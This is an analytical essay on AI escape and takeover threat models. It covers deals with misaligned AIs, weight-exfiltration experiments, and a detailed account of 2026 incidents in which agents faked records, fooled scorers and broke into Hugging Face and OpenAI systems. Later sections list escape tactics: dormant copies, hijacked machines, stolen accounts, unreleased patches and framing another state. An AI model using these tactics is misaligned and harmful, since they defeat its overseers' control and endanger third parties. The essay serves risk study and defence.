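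Redwood Research doubts that an AI could count on its successor to pursue its goals. If training can produce many different goals, two misaligned models are unlikely to end up with the same one. An AI may also be unsure what it would want after more thought, and even less sure what its successor would want. Sharing an indexical goal, such as concern for one's own welfare, doesn't help either, because the successor would care about its own welfare rather than the earlier AI's.

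Hao and Ho also asked models how they would configure a more capable successor before retiring. In 96% of responses, models without the identity training chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 48%, 44% and 43% of responses, respectively. Those that identified with their weights or running instance, which a successor wouldn't have, mostly left it to the operator.

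In another scenario, models could decide whether the successor kept whatever they identified with. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose to keep it at least 94% of the time. But models without the identity training kept their preferences 98% of the time, so the training can't be the cause of the high rate.

### Influencing successors, disclosure and deals

An AI that doesn't expect its successor to share its goal might try to train that goal into the successor. Redwood Research thinks this is generally a poor option. The developer failed to give the AI the intended goals, even though it could work openly and check the results. The AI would have to succeed at the same task in secret and with less feedback.

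The AI could instead sabotage its developer's work, as CoCo-Q does, to help any later AI that wanted to seize power. It would have to hope for a reward from a successor that doesn't exist yet and so can't agree to anything. Since sabotage doesn't require the ability to escape, the AI could turn against its developer before it is capable of either escape or takeover.

The AI could also tell its developer about its goal, but it would risk being retrained unless the developer had promised something in return. Even opening negotiations is risky, because the developer will remember what it learns, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. Redwood therefore suggests that developers regularly ask their AIs whether they want a deal, and promise to compensate any that reveal their misalignment.

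In Redwood's main proposal, the developer gives money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. In return, the AI shows how it is misaligned, reports security flaws and helps make later models safe. Most of the money stays invested until people have better tools for checking whether the AI kept its side of the deal.

Redwood proposes these deals for early AIs. Even a very ambitious AI with a 1% chance of winning might accept. Suppose humans have a 70% chance of keeping control, and the AI's help would raise this to 80%. If they promise the AI 3% of the future, its expected share is 2.4% and theirs is 77.6%. Even if the AI sees only a 50% chance that they will keep the promise, its expected share is 1.2%, which is more than the 1% it could expect from trying to take over. Deals therefore move the point of defection away from both thresholds while the AI is weak. An AI with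 the 43% chance of winning in the earlier example would want a much larger share.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) extends the case for trade to AIs stronger than humanity. It models a misaligned AI that wants resources and can either trade with people or steal from them, and argues that catastrophe is not inevitable. One reason it gives is that people have often cooperated without a government forcing them to.

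An AI might also be reluctant to betray people. In Saklakov's model, an aligned AI never confronts humans because its aversion to the act itself outweighs anything it could gain. A misaligned AI with a weaker form of this reluctance might still prefer a deal to a slightly better chance of winning by force.

### Why shifting power makes deals hard to keep

Both sides also have to believe that a deal will last. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model from political science in which two sides can divide a prize or fight over it. Fighting destroys part of the prize, so if they agree on each side's chances of winning, some division is always better for both than fighting.

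Suppose AIs have a 10% chance of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the prize. If they fight, the AIs can expect 8% of the original prize and humans can expect 72%. Any bargain that gives the AIs between 8% and 28% is better for both sides than war.

Now suppose the AIs will soon have a 70% chance of winning. They could then expect 56% from a war, so humans could hope to keep at most 44% in a new bargain. The AIs may promise to keep to the old bargain, but nothing will force them to do so once they are stronger. Humans would do better to fight now, and AIs that foresee this have a reason to strike first. Goldstein's examples include Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

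Goldstein thinks sudden shifts in power may be among the most dangerous, since two sides can sometimes keep renegotiating during gradual ones. He also points out that some compromises themselves shift power. For example, agreeing to an off switch makes an AI weaker.

In Goldstein's account, humans are losing power because AIs as a group keep improving. But a single model will have more capable successors, and its developer will have those successors working for it, along with better tools for finding hidden goals. Unless the model itself keeps improving, it is losing power to both its successors and its developer. By Goldstein's reasoning, the model, rather than humans, then has a motive to act early, though its chances may be too poor for that to be worthwhile.

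The problem of trust is also reversed, because the model now has to trust the developer to keep its promise. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of winning today and will have a 1% chance after its replacement arrives. A developer that promises it 9% of the future now could offer it almost nothing later. This is a good reason to put the money in an independent foundation. But the foundation can't protect the model from a hostile successor, so a model that accepts the deal has an interest in humans staying in control.

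A model whose successors share its goal can wait, because its side is gaining power. If a developer varies its training methods, its models will be less willing to wait but will also have more reason to accept a deal, so the developer should have a deal ready to offer.

### How well would the AI reason?

People disagree about how well a misaligned AI would judge whether to act or wait. On one view, the first AIs able to take over won't be consistently rational, so some will try to break out too early and others will wait when they should act. On the other view, any AI with a real chance of takeover, say more than 5%, will reason well about most things, including when to act. Even its supporters expect weaker AIs to do reckless things.

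The dispute is therefore about AIs close to the takeover threshold, and about whether an AI that understands the world well would also reason well about its own goals and future versions of itself. Training might not select for that kind of reasoning, and Hao and Ho's results give this doubt some support. Before the identity training, models were more willing to be replaced by an unrelated model than by an identical copy. The training used only a small set of short dialogues, but it reversed this preference in most versions. An AI could be excellent at hacking and still have no settled view on whether its copy counts as itself. But the models in the experiment were far weaker than an AI that could take over, and a stronger one might have worked this out.

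The AI may not have one stable goal. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* notes that researchers disagree about how coherent the goals of current systems are.

Even if most AIs judge the timing well, the first to defect may be one that judges it badly. If 20 misaligned models each had an independent 10% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. *D* therefore depends heavily on the least careful model. *D* could even fall below *E*, because an AI can overestimate its chance of escaping as easily as its chance of taking over.

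## What AI systems have done when they could get out

If some AIs act too early, there should be cases by now. Models have been breaking out of test environments since at least the spring of 2026, and in March of that year the best ones could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments inside their developers' organisations. Several break-outs are well documented, but whether any of the systems involved was trying to leave is less clear.

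### Tests that tempted models to copy themselves

The earliest evidence comes from experiments in which researchers gave a model a reason to escape and an easy way to do it. In 2024 Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave several models a goal and told them to pursue it at all costs. While working, a model would find a memo saying that its developers planned to replace it with a model that had a different goal, along with what looked like its own weights and a server to copy them to. According to a summary by Air and colleagues, frontier models sometimes tried to copy the weights. OpenAI's o1 did so in 2% of cases in one setting, and Claude 3 Opus also tried.

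Claude 3 Opus made further attempts to get its weights out in experiments that Anthropic and Redwood Research ran the same year. The researchers led it to believe that Anthropic was training it to comply with harmful requests, then gave it a chance to escape.

In both experiments the models reacted to the threat of losing a goal, which is what replacement risk represented in the choice between escaping and waiting. But they seem to have reasoned little about what a copy would do next. A copy on one server, where its developer could easily find it, has almost no chance of achieving anything, so by that calculation they should have waited. The researchers also supplied things that a real AI would have to find for itself, including the goal in Apollo's experiment. The experiments showed that a model could work out that copying its weights might protect its goal, but they could not show how often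 a model would look for a chance to do so.

A model may also copy itself just to get a job done. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2025), in which over half of the models tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a cluster. In its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute has seen no model try to replicate without pressure of this kind.

In 2026 researchers also reported that models in staged tests sometimes protected other models. An AI that cares about its peers might help one of them escape even if it had nothing to gain itself. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer helped one another a great deal without anyone having staged the situation.

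### How the Hugging Face incident unfolded

OpenAI traces the incident to 8 May 2026, when an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive but had no internet access. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept trying to complete it and attempted to get online through an internal server that supplies agents with software packages. It failed, but it left a file behind. Four days later, another agent, which was missing a protein database, left a note on the server asking other agents for it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, they were using the server both as a message board and as a route to the internet.

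An internal team noticed some of this at the time. In late June, agents taking a cybersecurity test gained administrator control of the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI then set up a new one, which wiped the messages, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

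ExploitGym is a test that gives an AI agent a program with a known flaw. The agent must use the flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, which proves that it broke in. OpenAI used the test to measure how well its models could hack, so it turned off the safeguards that would normally stop them. It launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which could run for days. They were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but within about a day some had done both.

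OpenAI later let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, read the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

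Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have submitted it and received a perfect score. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had got the flag by the wrong method. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI was not running one.

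The agents tried to tamper with the scoring, fake the records of their own actions and replace the programs they were supposed to break into with easier ones. They also looked for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might reveal how the scorer worked, and thought Hugging Face might have some. On 10 July an agent found login details for Hugging Face that users had left exposed online. The next morning the same agent found a way to read files on the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join in. They then ran their own commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

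Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Most had already stopped, because something ended a large share of the runs at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators don't know what ended the runs, so nobody can say what those agents would have done next.

On 19 July, agents broke into OpenAI's own systems again and gained administrator control of a cluster in its research environment. Some of them ran on a different unreleased model and had used keys left behind by the earlier agents to get back in. The break-in set off the alarm that led OpenAI, a day later, to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face.

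### What the agents were after

The first accounts described the agents as looking for answers and hardly aware that they were doing anything wrong. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents might not have considered their actions cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who had worked on the company's technical post-mortem and thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI's technical report also says that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks.

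Wijk and colleagues came to a somewhat different view after reading the agents' reasoning. They took 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and had an AI model list each agent's reason or reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
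| Shared infrastructure or login details in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60 of the 100, the main reason was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check in detail how they had sorted the reasons, and the two motives are hard to separate, since an agent might want a record of another run for either purpose. Still, none of the categories involves escaping from OpenAI.

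The agents also knew that Hugging Face was off limits. One noted in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server", and another went ahead with the attack because its task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. The investigators found no agent in the transcripts they checked that believed the attack was an intended part of the test.

A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, though it kept exploring with stolen credentials. A third asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request private data, using a machine that the agents had already broken into, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering.

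None of the agents told a human. The investigators searched all their transcripts for agents that had thought about doing so and found between three and six.

The agents' deception was mostly aimed at the imaginary scorer. At least 96 transcripts contain faked records of commands, all of which appeared to the investigators to be small experiments. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks. They seldom wrote about hiding from people. The clearest cases of this involved Hugging Face, such as a malicious change to its code with a harmless-looking description.

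### Whether any weights left

In its account of the attack, OpenAI describes in some detail what the agents took from Hugging Face and does not report that any agent copied model weights. Wijk and colleagues don't report it either, but they could not rule it out because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the extent of the security breach and everything that happened after 13 July.

An agent probably did not get that far. Getting into Hugging Face brought the agents no closer to the servers that hold their weights. The 19 July break-in is more worrying because it happened inside OpenAI and the agents obtained access tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps its passwords and keys. By 23 July the company had shut down the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. It would have had good reason to do this even if it had found no signs of copying.

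An agent might be able to get out without taking its weights. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) argues that stolen weights are becoming less central, and that what an agent does with access to a model over the internet is coming to matter more. An agent could copy only its notes, its instructions and the software that runs its commands to an outside machine, then use a stolen account to keep running the model on OpenAI's servers, possibly at the account owner's expense. OpenAI could stop this by closing the account, but it would first have to notice. Neither OpenAI nor the investigators report that any agent did this in July. The agents did control machines outside OpenAI, which they used to run commands and pass on data.

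In terms of the stages set out earlier, the agents left a test environment and gained control of some of their developer's computers, but there is no evidence that they ran a copy of a model anywhere.

### Similar incidents elsewhere

On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations. According to Anadolu Agency, the break-ins happened during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had misconfigured, the earliest in April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

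Those figures don't show what the models thought they were doing. If a mistake in the set-up lets a model reach a real company when it is supposed to attack a simulated one, the model may think the real company is part of the exercise. If so, it has made a dangerous error without deciding to break out. This explanation doesn't fit OpenAI's agents, because they wrote down that Hugging Face was out of scope.

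The UK AI Security Institute has also published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during its cyber tests. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from companies other than OpenAI have also set up improvised message boards.

### Did they defect because they could?

If AI systems defect as soon as they can get out, agents that found a way out should have used it to escape. They would have looked for their weights or for outside computers to run on, whether or not they were stuck on their tasks, and they would have tried hard to hide what they were doing.

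Agents joined the attack quickly, which seems to support this. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. Agents also prepared ways to come back. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created on its systems.

But the 90% doesn't measure how often agents leave when they can. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of the total. Most of the others may never have found the board, so we can't count them as having chosen to stay. Those that found it had usually gone looking because they couldn't do their tasks.

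The way the agents used their access is stronger evidence against the idea. The agent that coordinated much of the work on the board had an unusually large budget and sent out hundreds of assignments. It was interested in Hugging Face because it hoped the company's machines might be connected to the programs in its test. Its helpers found no connection, and it then seems to have lost interest. By that point the agents had deep access to a company that stores a large share of the world's open AI models. An agent that wanted to live outside OpenAI would have had many uses for that access.

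Many agents were also willing to end their own runs. The group wanted to know what happened after an agent submitted its work or when its target program crashed, and could find out only if an agent tried it. Recruiters looked for agents that were nearly out of budget or that believed the scorer would fail them anyway. In one exchange, an agent could go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another agent hesitated because it had a large budget left, but the others persuaded it, and it concluded that its prospects were probably close to zero already.

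Sacrificing the running instance is strange behaviour for a system that is trying to survive, unless it identifies with its weights. The sacrifices show only that these agents did not put that instance's survival first.

The incident is also a limited test. The July agents could leave a sandbox, but if they could not get their weights out and run them somewhere safe, they may have stayed for lack of an alternative. The agents that took over OpenAI's research cluster on 19 July came closer to having a real choice, since controlling the cluster might have let them start copies of themselves. Responders shut down six workloads that agents had created there, and OpenAI does not describe any of them as running a model. But the agents had only about a day before OpenAI intervened, so they may have run out of time.

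### Were they only trying to pass the test?

On this reading, the agents broke rules because it seemed to help them score well, and they had no plan to leave. We would then expect the agents with the hardest tasks to behave worst. We would also expect agents in general to attack things that might affect their score, hide their conduct from whatever graded them, and stop pursuing anything that turned out to be useless.

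Agents were much more likely to end up on the message board when their tasks were very hard. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and many of these are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22% of the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the board, so a task from this set was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents were also more likely to end up on the board the longer OpenAI let them work. If they had been looking for a way out all along, it's hard to see why those with solvable tasks would have been so much less interested.

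OpenAI can also partly explain where the behaviour came from. In training, agents had sometimes earned rewards by probing systems outside their tasks. One agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, on a site that offered no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had far more power over the machine than it should have, used this to take control, and changed the time. The training rewarded it for succeeding. During one of the training runs that produced the research model, this kind of probing became more common, and agents that were supposed to work alone shared information more often.

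When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software it gives customers, which encourage a model to stay within bounds, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. A system with a serious plan of its own would not be so easy to dissuade. However, these results are preliminary and come from the company whose models did the damage, and a model that behaves well when it seems to be working for a customer might just be more careful in that setting.

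The agents' treatment of one another fits less well with the idea that they cared only about their own scores. Agents repeatedly ruined their own chances so that agents they didn't know could learn something about the scorer, and some described this in their reasoning as altruistic. They also shared their discoveries freely. The agent that started the board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more time. Wijk and colleagues looked for free-riding and didn't notice any.

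Two-thirds of the agents in the sample were also interested in infrastructure or credentials in general, sometimes without knowing how these would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers thought it might find something useful in old logs, and added that it could help the "broader ecosystem". One agent reasoned that general capabilities could be useful to its community of peers. Writers on AI risk have long expected a power-seeking system to think this way, because access and resources are useful for almost any goal.

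The most likely explanation is that training had rewarded the agents for cooperating and exploring, and they kept doing both in a situation where nobody wanted them to. On this reading, they were trying to beat the test as a group and acquired whatever power seemed likely to help.

An AI that wants to pass using means its developers would never accept is misaligned in the sense used here, and the attack counts as defection. The agents' goal was small and would have been satisfied within days. They did not need to be capable of takeover, or even of surviving outside OpenAI, to act on it. For an AI of this kind, *D* can lie below any useful version of *E*.

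Agents like these could also escape without aiming to, if running a copy on someone else's machine helped them finish a task, and the copy might keep running after the task ended. In a similar case, the July agents left behind keys they had collected for their own tests. A week later, agents running on a different model used those keys to take over part of OpenAI's research environment, which no agent seems to have planned.

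### Would a patient AI appear in this record?

The last possibility is that the recorded cases include only careless AIs. An AI that had decided to wait would pass up the chance to misbehave in a staged test, do its work and stay away from message boards. We would see no misbehavior, which makes the idea very hard to test. But it does lead to some predictions about the models that misbehaved.

The research model behind most of the attack was not a patient schemer. Nearly all of the attackers were copies of it, so if training had given it a secret long-term goal and the sense to wait, most of them should have had both. Joining a noisy attack on a well-known company was about the worst thing they could do for such a goal, and OpenAI responded by deactivating and encrypting the model and stopping related ones. Copies that already knew the attack was out of bounds had strong reasons to stay out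 of it, yet over 90% of those that had been on the board for a few hours joined in. The model might still have had hidden goals and very poor judgement, but in that case it was not patient.

The agents' written reasoning also suggests that they were not planning to leave. They wrote openly about cheating, faking records and breaking into companies, apparently because they assumed that the scorer would read their actions but not their thoughts. They would probably have written about a plan to leave too. A long and careful deception by a current model ought to leave some trace in its written reasoning.

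The trace is useful only if somebody finds it, and the events of 2026 give little reason for confidence that somebody will. The agents involved made no great effort to hide from people, yet they passed notes to one another for two months before OpenAI's security leaders understood what the board was. The company learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face's own announcement, and took four more days to connect the attack with its own agents. Six days after reporting that all of the research models had been shut down, it found another version still running.

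Outside the companies, even fewer people are in a position to notice. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in security, intelligence and AI about how to detect an AI operating beyond human control. In June 2026, a month before the attack, they wrote that nobody had yet confirmed such an incident in the real world. But they found that outsiders can't see much of the most useful evidence, such as a developer's internal logs. A big cloud provider could check the traffic of an AI that uses its services, but an AI that runs entirely on its own hardware leaves much less to check.

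The investigators may have missed things. They spent six days at OpenAI with over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught the agents making mistakes and siding with the agents they were reading about. They didn't catch their own agents lying, but aren't confident they would have.

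OpenAI put together most of the collection by searching for agents that had accessed the message board, and added others whose transcripts contained signs of the break-in. This was a sensible way to study the attack, but it did not produce a sample of everything the agents did that week. Tens of thousands of agents were running, and the search would have missed one that finished its task without revealing its plans.

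## What happens after an escape

Suppose an AI copies its weights to a rented server and runs them there. Whether escaping was a good move for the AI depends largely on *r*, the chance that the escaped copies eventually take over. The earlier examples set *r* at 0.3 for illustration. Nobody can measure *r* before an AI escapes, but we can work out what the copies would need to grow and what people could do to stop them.

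### What holds the copies back

A copy needs the right hardware. In Palisade's experiments, Air and colleagues ran a Qwen model with 27 billion weights on a single A100, a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and one with 122 billion weights on two of the newer H100s. The best closed models are probably much larger, so they would need more chips, wired closely together because the chips exchange data constantly while the model runs. An AI of this size could not easily spread across thousands of home computers.

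The copies also need an income. Suppose each one costs $5,000 a month to run, which is in the range for the larger Qwen model, and earns $6,000. If the copies spend the surplus on more copies, their number grows by 20% a month. If people find and shut down a share *d* of them each month, the number is multiplied each month by:

1.2 × (1 − *d*)

The table starts with 100 copies.

| Share shut down each month | Copies after one year | Copies after two years |
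|---|---|---|
| 0 | 892 | 7,950 |
| 5% | 482 | 2,320 |
| 10% | 252 | 634 |
| 20% | 61 | 38 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

The population of copies shrinks if people remove more than one in six each month. Even the assumed income is optimistic by present standards, since Claude Opus 4.7 earned nothing in any of its four attempts to make money.

The rest of the world's AI is growing too. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, or about 14% a month. The escaped copies would therefore lose ground to the rest if people removed only about 5% of them each month. With no removals, they would gain very slowly. If one copy counts as one worker, 100 copies would need about 17 years to catch up with a developer that started with 7 million digital workers and grew at the world's rate.

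The copies would also fall behind newer models in ability. If the time horizon METR measures keeps doubling every four months, a model released a year after the escape will complete tasks eight times as long as the escaped AI can. The escaped AI could try to train a better version of itself, but training takes far more computing power than running copies. Training could also change its goal, which may be what it escaped to avoid.

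### What helps them

An AI that can break into computers can run copies of itself without paying for hardware. If each copy took a week to find a suitable machine and install another copy there, 100 copies would become more than 100,000 in ten weeks. This growth couldn't last, because few badly defended computers have the right chips, and owners of expensive chips have good reason to notice when someone else is using them. But it might last long enough to make the copies very hard to remove. Air and colleagues point out that people can't contain such an AI at a single point and would have to disable every copy. If the copies kept doubling every week, disabling 99% of them would set the AI back by less than seven weeks.

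Newer models are also less likely to give up. In July 2026, OpenAI described a model built to work for long periods. OpenAI's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept looking for ways around them. An escaped copy would need this persistence, because it has no user to return to when it meets an obstacle.

A rogue state could shelter the AI, as in a scenario on the If Anyone Builds It website, and provide it with chips, electricity and protection from the police. Some governments would probably be interested, since they would like to have the weights anyway. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Companies at that level can withstand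 ordinary cyberattacks but remain vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in August that its defences were also not good enough against sophisticated insiders. An AI agent working inside the company is in much the same position as an insider.

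If an escaped AI took refuge with a government, that government would own the machines it ran on and could retrain it or switch it off as easily as the developer could. The AI would be better off only if the government were more careless than the developer, or had goals closer to the AI's own.

Running costs should fall over time. Epoch AI reports that prices fall 13-fold a year. At that rate, a copy that costs $5,000 a month to run today would cost about $385 a month a year from now. An escaped AI wouldn't get the whole saving, because part of it comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing. To get that part, the AI would have to replace itself with a smaller model and risk that model having different goals.

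The developer can no longer retrain the escaped AI, so the AI could also wait. Its weights are a file that costs very little to store. It could leave dormant copies in several places, with a small program to start them once computers were cheaper or people had stopped looking. This keeps the AI's goal safe, but the copies learn nothing while dormant, and they would restart in a world with much stronger models.

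To win from outside, the copies have to survive the first search, grow large enough to matter and still be able to compete with newer AIs. If the chances of these three steps were 50%, 30% and 20%, *r* would be 0.03, a tenth of the figure used before. With the other numbers unchanged, the AI would not attempt an escape that its developer was bound to notice unless its risk of being replaced were above about 48% every three months. The three chances are invented, but *r* has to be low if the copies must get past several obstacles, each likely to stop them.

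### How people might respond

People have to find the copies before they can remove them. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed had most confidence in monitoring traffic to the few cloud companies that run frontier models. An agent that depends on one of these companies has to contact it for every step of its reasoning. An AI running its own weights on a stolen machine would produce no such traffic, but purchases of computing power and odd bills might still reveal it. Great skill used for a trivial aim might also reveal it, such as an attack as sophisticated as a national intelligence service's on a target that no such service would care about. Bollinger and colleagues rate an AI's replication across servers as hard to detect from outside, but much easier for an investigator with legal access to companies' records. The cloud companies could see the most, but at present they aren't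 the ones looking for this.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which RAND tested how officials might handle the aftermath of an escape. Current and former officials and analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading around the world and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

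The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both. They also found that the government had no detailed plan for shutting down particular machines and little ability to do so, since private companies run most of them and many come from abroad. They identified some measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centres that the attacker might have taken over.

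Four groups discussing an invented crisis can't tell us how a real one would go. The scenario also gave the AI a large head start, because it had already spread before the players heard of it. But the confusion over blame is plausible, and it would give the AI's copies time. An AI that understood this could make its attacks look like China's.

RAND has also examined what governments could do if an AI had already spread everywhere. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly and alone against an AI that is about to cause a catastrophe and does not need human maintainers.

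One way to stop an escaped AI would be to set off nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the electronics below. At its strongest, the pulse could induce 500 volts in a wire one centimetre long. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken it tenfold, and data centres are often sturdy buildings. Each explosion would produce strong fields over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 explosions. Other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and strike back. The pulse would also wreck power grids that people needed, while an AI with shielded robots might keep operating.

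Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but still very harmful. Its address system, which turns names into the numbers that computers use, relies on 13 root servers run by twelve organisations, nine of them in the United States. If all 13 servers went down, most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numbers directly. Disabling the 10 or 20 largest exchanges, where networks connect, along with the most important undersea cables, would disrupt most of the world's traffic without stopping it. Neither method would remove the AI from the computers it already occupied, and people would have to hunt for it there without the internet.

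The last option is to release other AI programs against the rogue one. Vermeer describes "digital vermin" that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and hunter programs that would delete it. Nobody has built either, and people could lose control of these programs too.

He concludes that none of these measures is likely to work reliably, so governments should focus on planning ahead and preventing such an AI from spreading. He deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he thinks would probably be better whenever people can identify specific targets.

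That exception covers most early escapes. Cloud companies and the police could handle an AI with a few hundred copies on rented machines. Milder measures stop working once the copies are too numerous or too well hidden, and the remaining measures are so destructive that a government might hesitate to use them. The outcome may therefore depend more on whether the response comes in the first weeks than on how strong it could be.

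### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence of how a developer reacts when its agents go beyond the limits set for them. *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any work that let them execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It later restored a more restricted way of running code.

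In August OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to attack and strengthen its own research environments. It held back its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then told teams of AI agents to try to break out. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted training on 1 October. It said it had found no route to the internet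 that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the error in February, before anyone knew it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. Software all over the internet was therefore still vulnerable. An escaped AI looking for computers to hijack could search for other flaws whose fixes have been written but not released.

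During these pauses, OpenAI stopped valuable work, looked hard for further problems and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But the pauses lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI decided for itself when to end them. In October, METR and Redwood Research described a flaw, found earlier in the year, that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

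A pause stops agents running on the developer's own computers, but it wouldn't stop a copy running elsewhere if the weights had left the company. When OpenAI postponed the release of an open-weight model in July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said one reason was that nobody can recall weights once they are out, according to *Techcrunch*, a Greek news item from Liberal.gr. He was talking about publishing weights on purpose, but the same is true of weights that an AI has copied.

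A pause in AI development might help the escaped copies, because they would have longer before they faced a stronger model. A developer whose model had escaped could argue that it needed to train a better AI quickly to find the copies. This would be a good argument if the new model were trustworthy, but the same developer would be training it and might repeat the flaw in the first model's training.

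The developer would also lose control of the decision. It would need cloud companies to search their machines and governments to act abroad, and they might demand protections it had resisted. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official quoted by The Free Press Journal, lists protections such as isolating systems from outside networks and restricting employees' access to sensitive information. These measures could slow development, which a company might accept after a confirmed escape. If it only suspected an escape, it would have strong reasons to keep quiet and hope it was wrong, and the first weeks might pass before anyone else started looking.

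### Catastrophe without takeover

So far an escape has counted as a failure if the copies don't take over, which is how an AI with an ambitious goal would see it. But an escape that doesn't lead to a takeover could still harm people. Sotala introduces the term "major strategic advantage" for a level of technology and other advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, meaning one that might do serious damage to human well-being around the world and kill ten million people or more. The attack in RAND's exercise killed 26 people, far fewer than that, but still had officials discussing war with China.

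An AI might reach this level long before it could take over, because a single dangerous skill could be enough, such as making biological weapons, attacking computer systems or manipulating people. Sotala points out that an AI with the right access may not even need to be cleverer than us, since a person of ordinary intelligence who controlled a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war.

An escaped AI could kill many people even if killing wasn't its goal. It might launch an attack as part of a takeover that then failed, and Sotala mentions an AI that acts too early and kills hundreds of millions. Or it might threaten an attack to make governments leave it alone, and carry out the threat when they didn't. People could also cause much of the harm. If a government responded with the nuclear explosions Vermeer discusses, the resulting loss of electricity might kill more people than the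 AI had, even if the AI lost.

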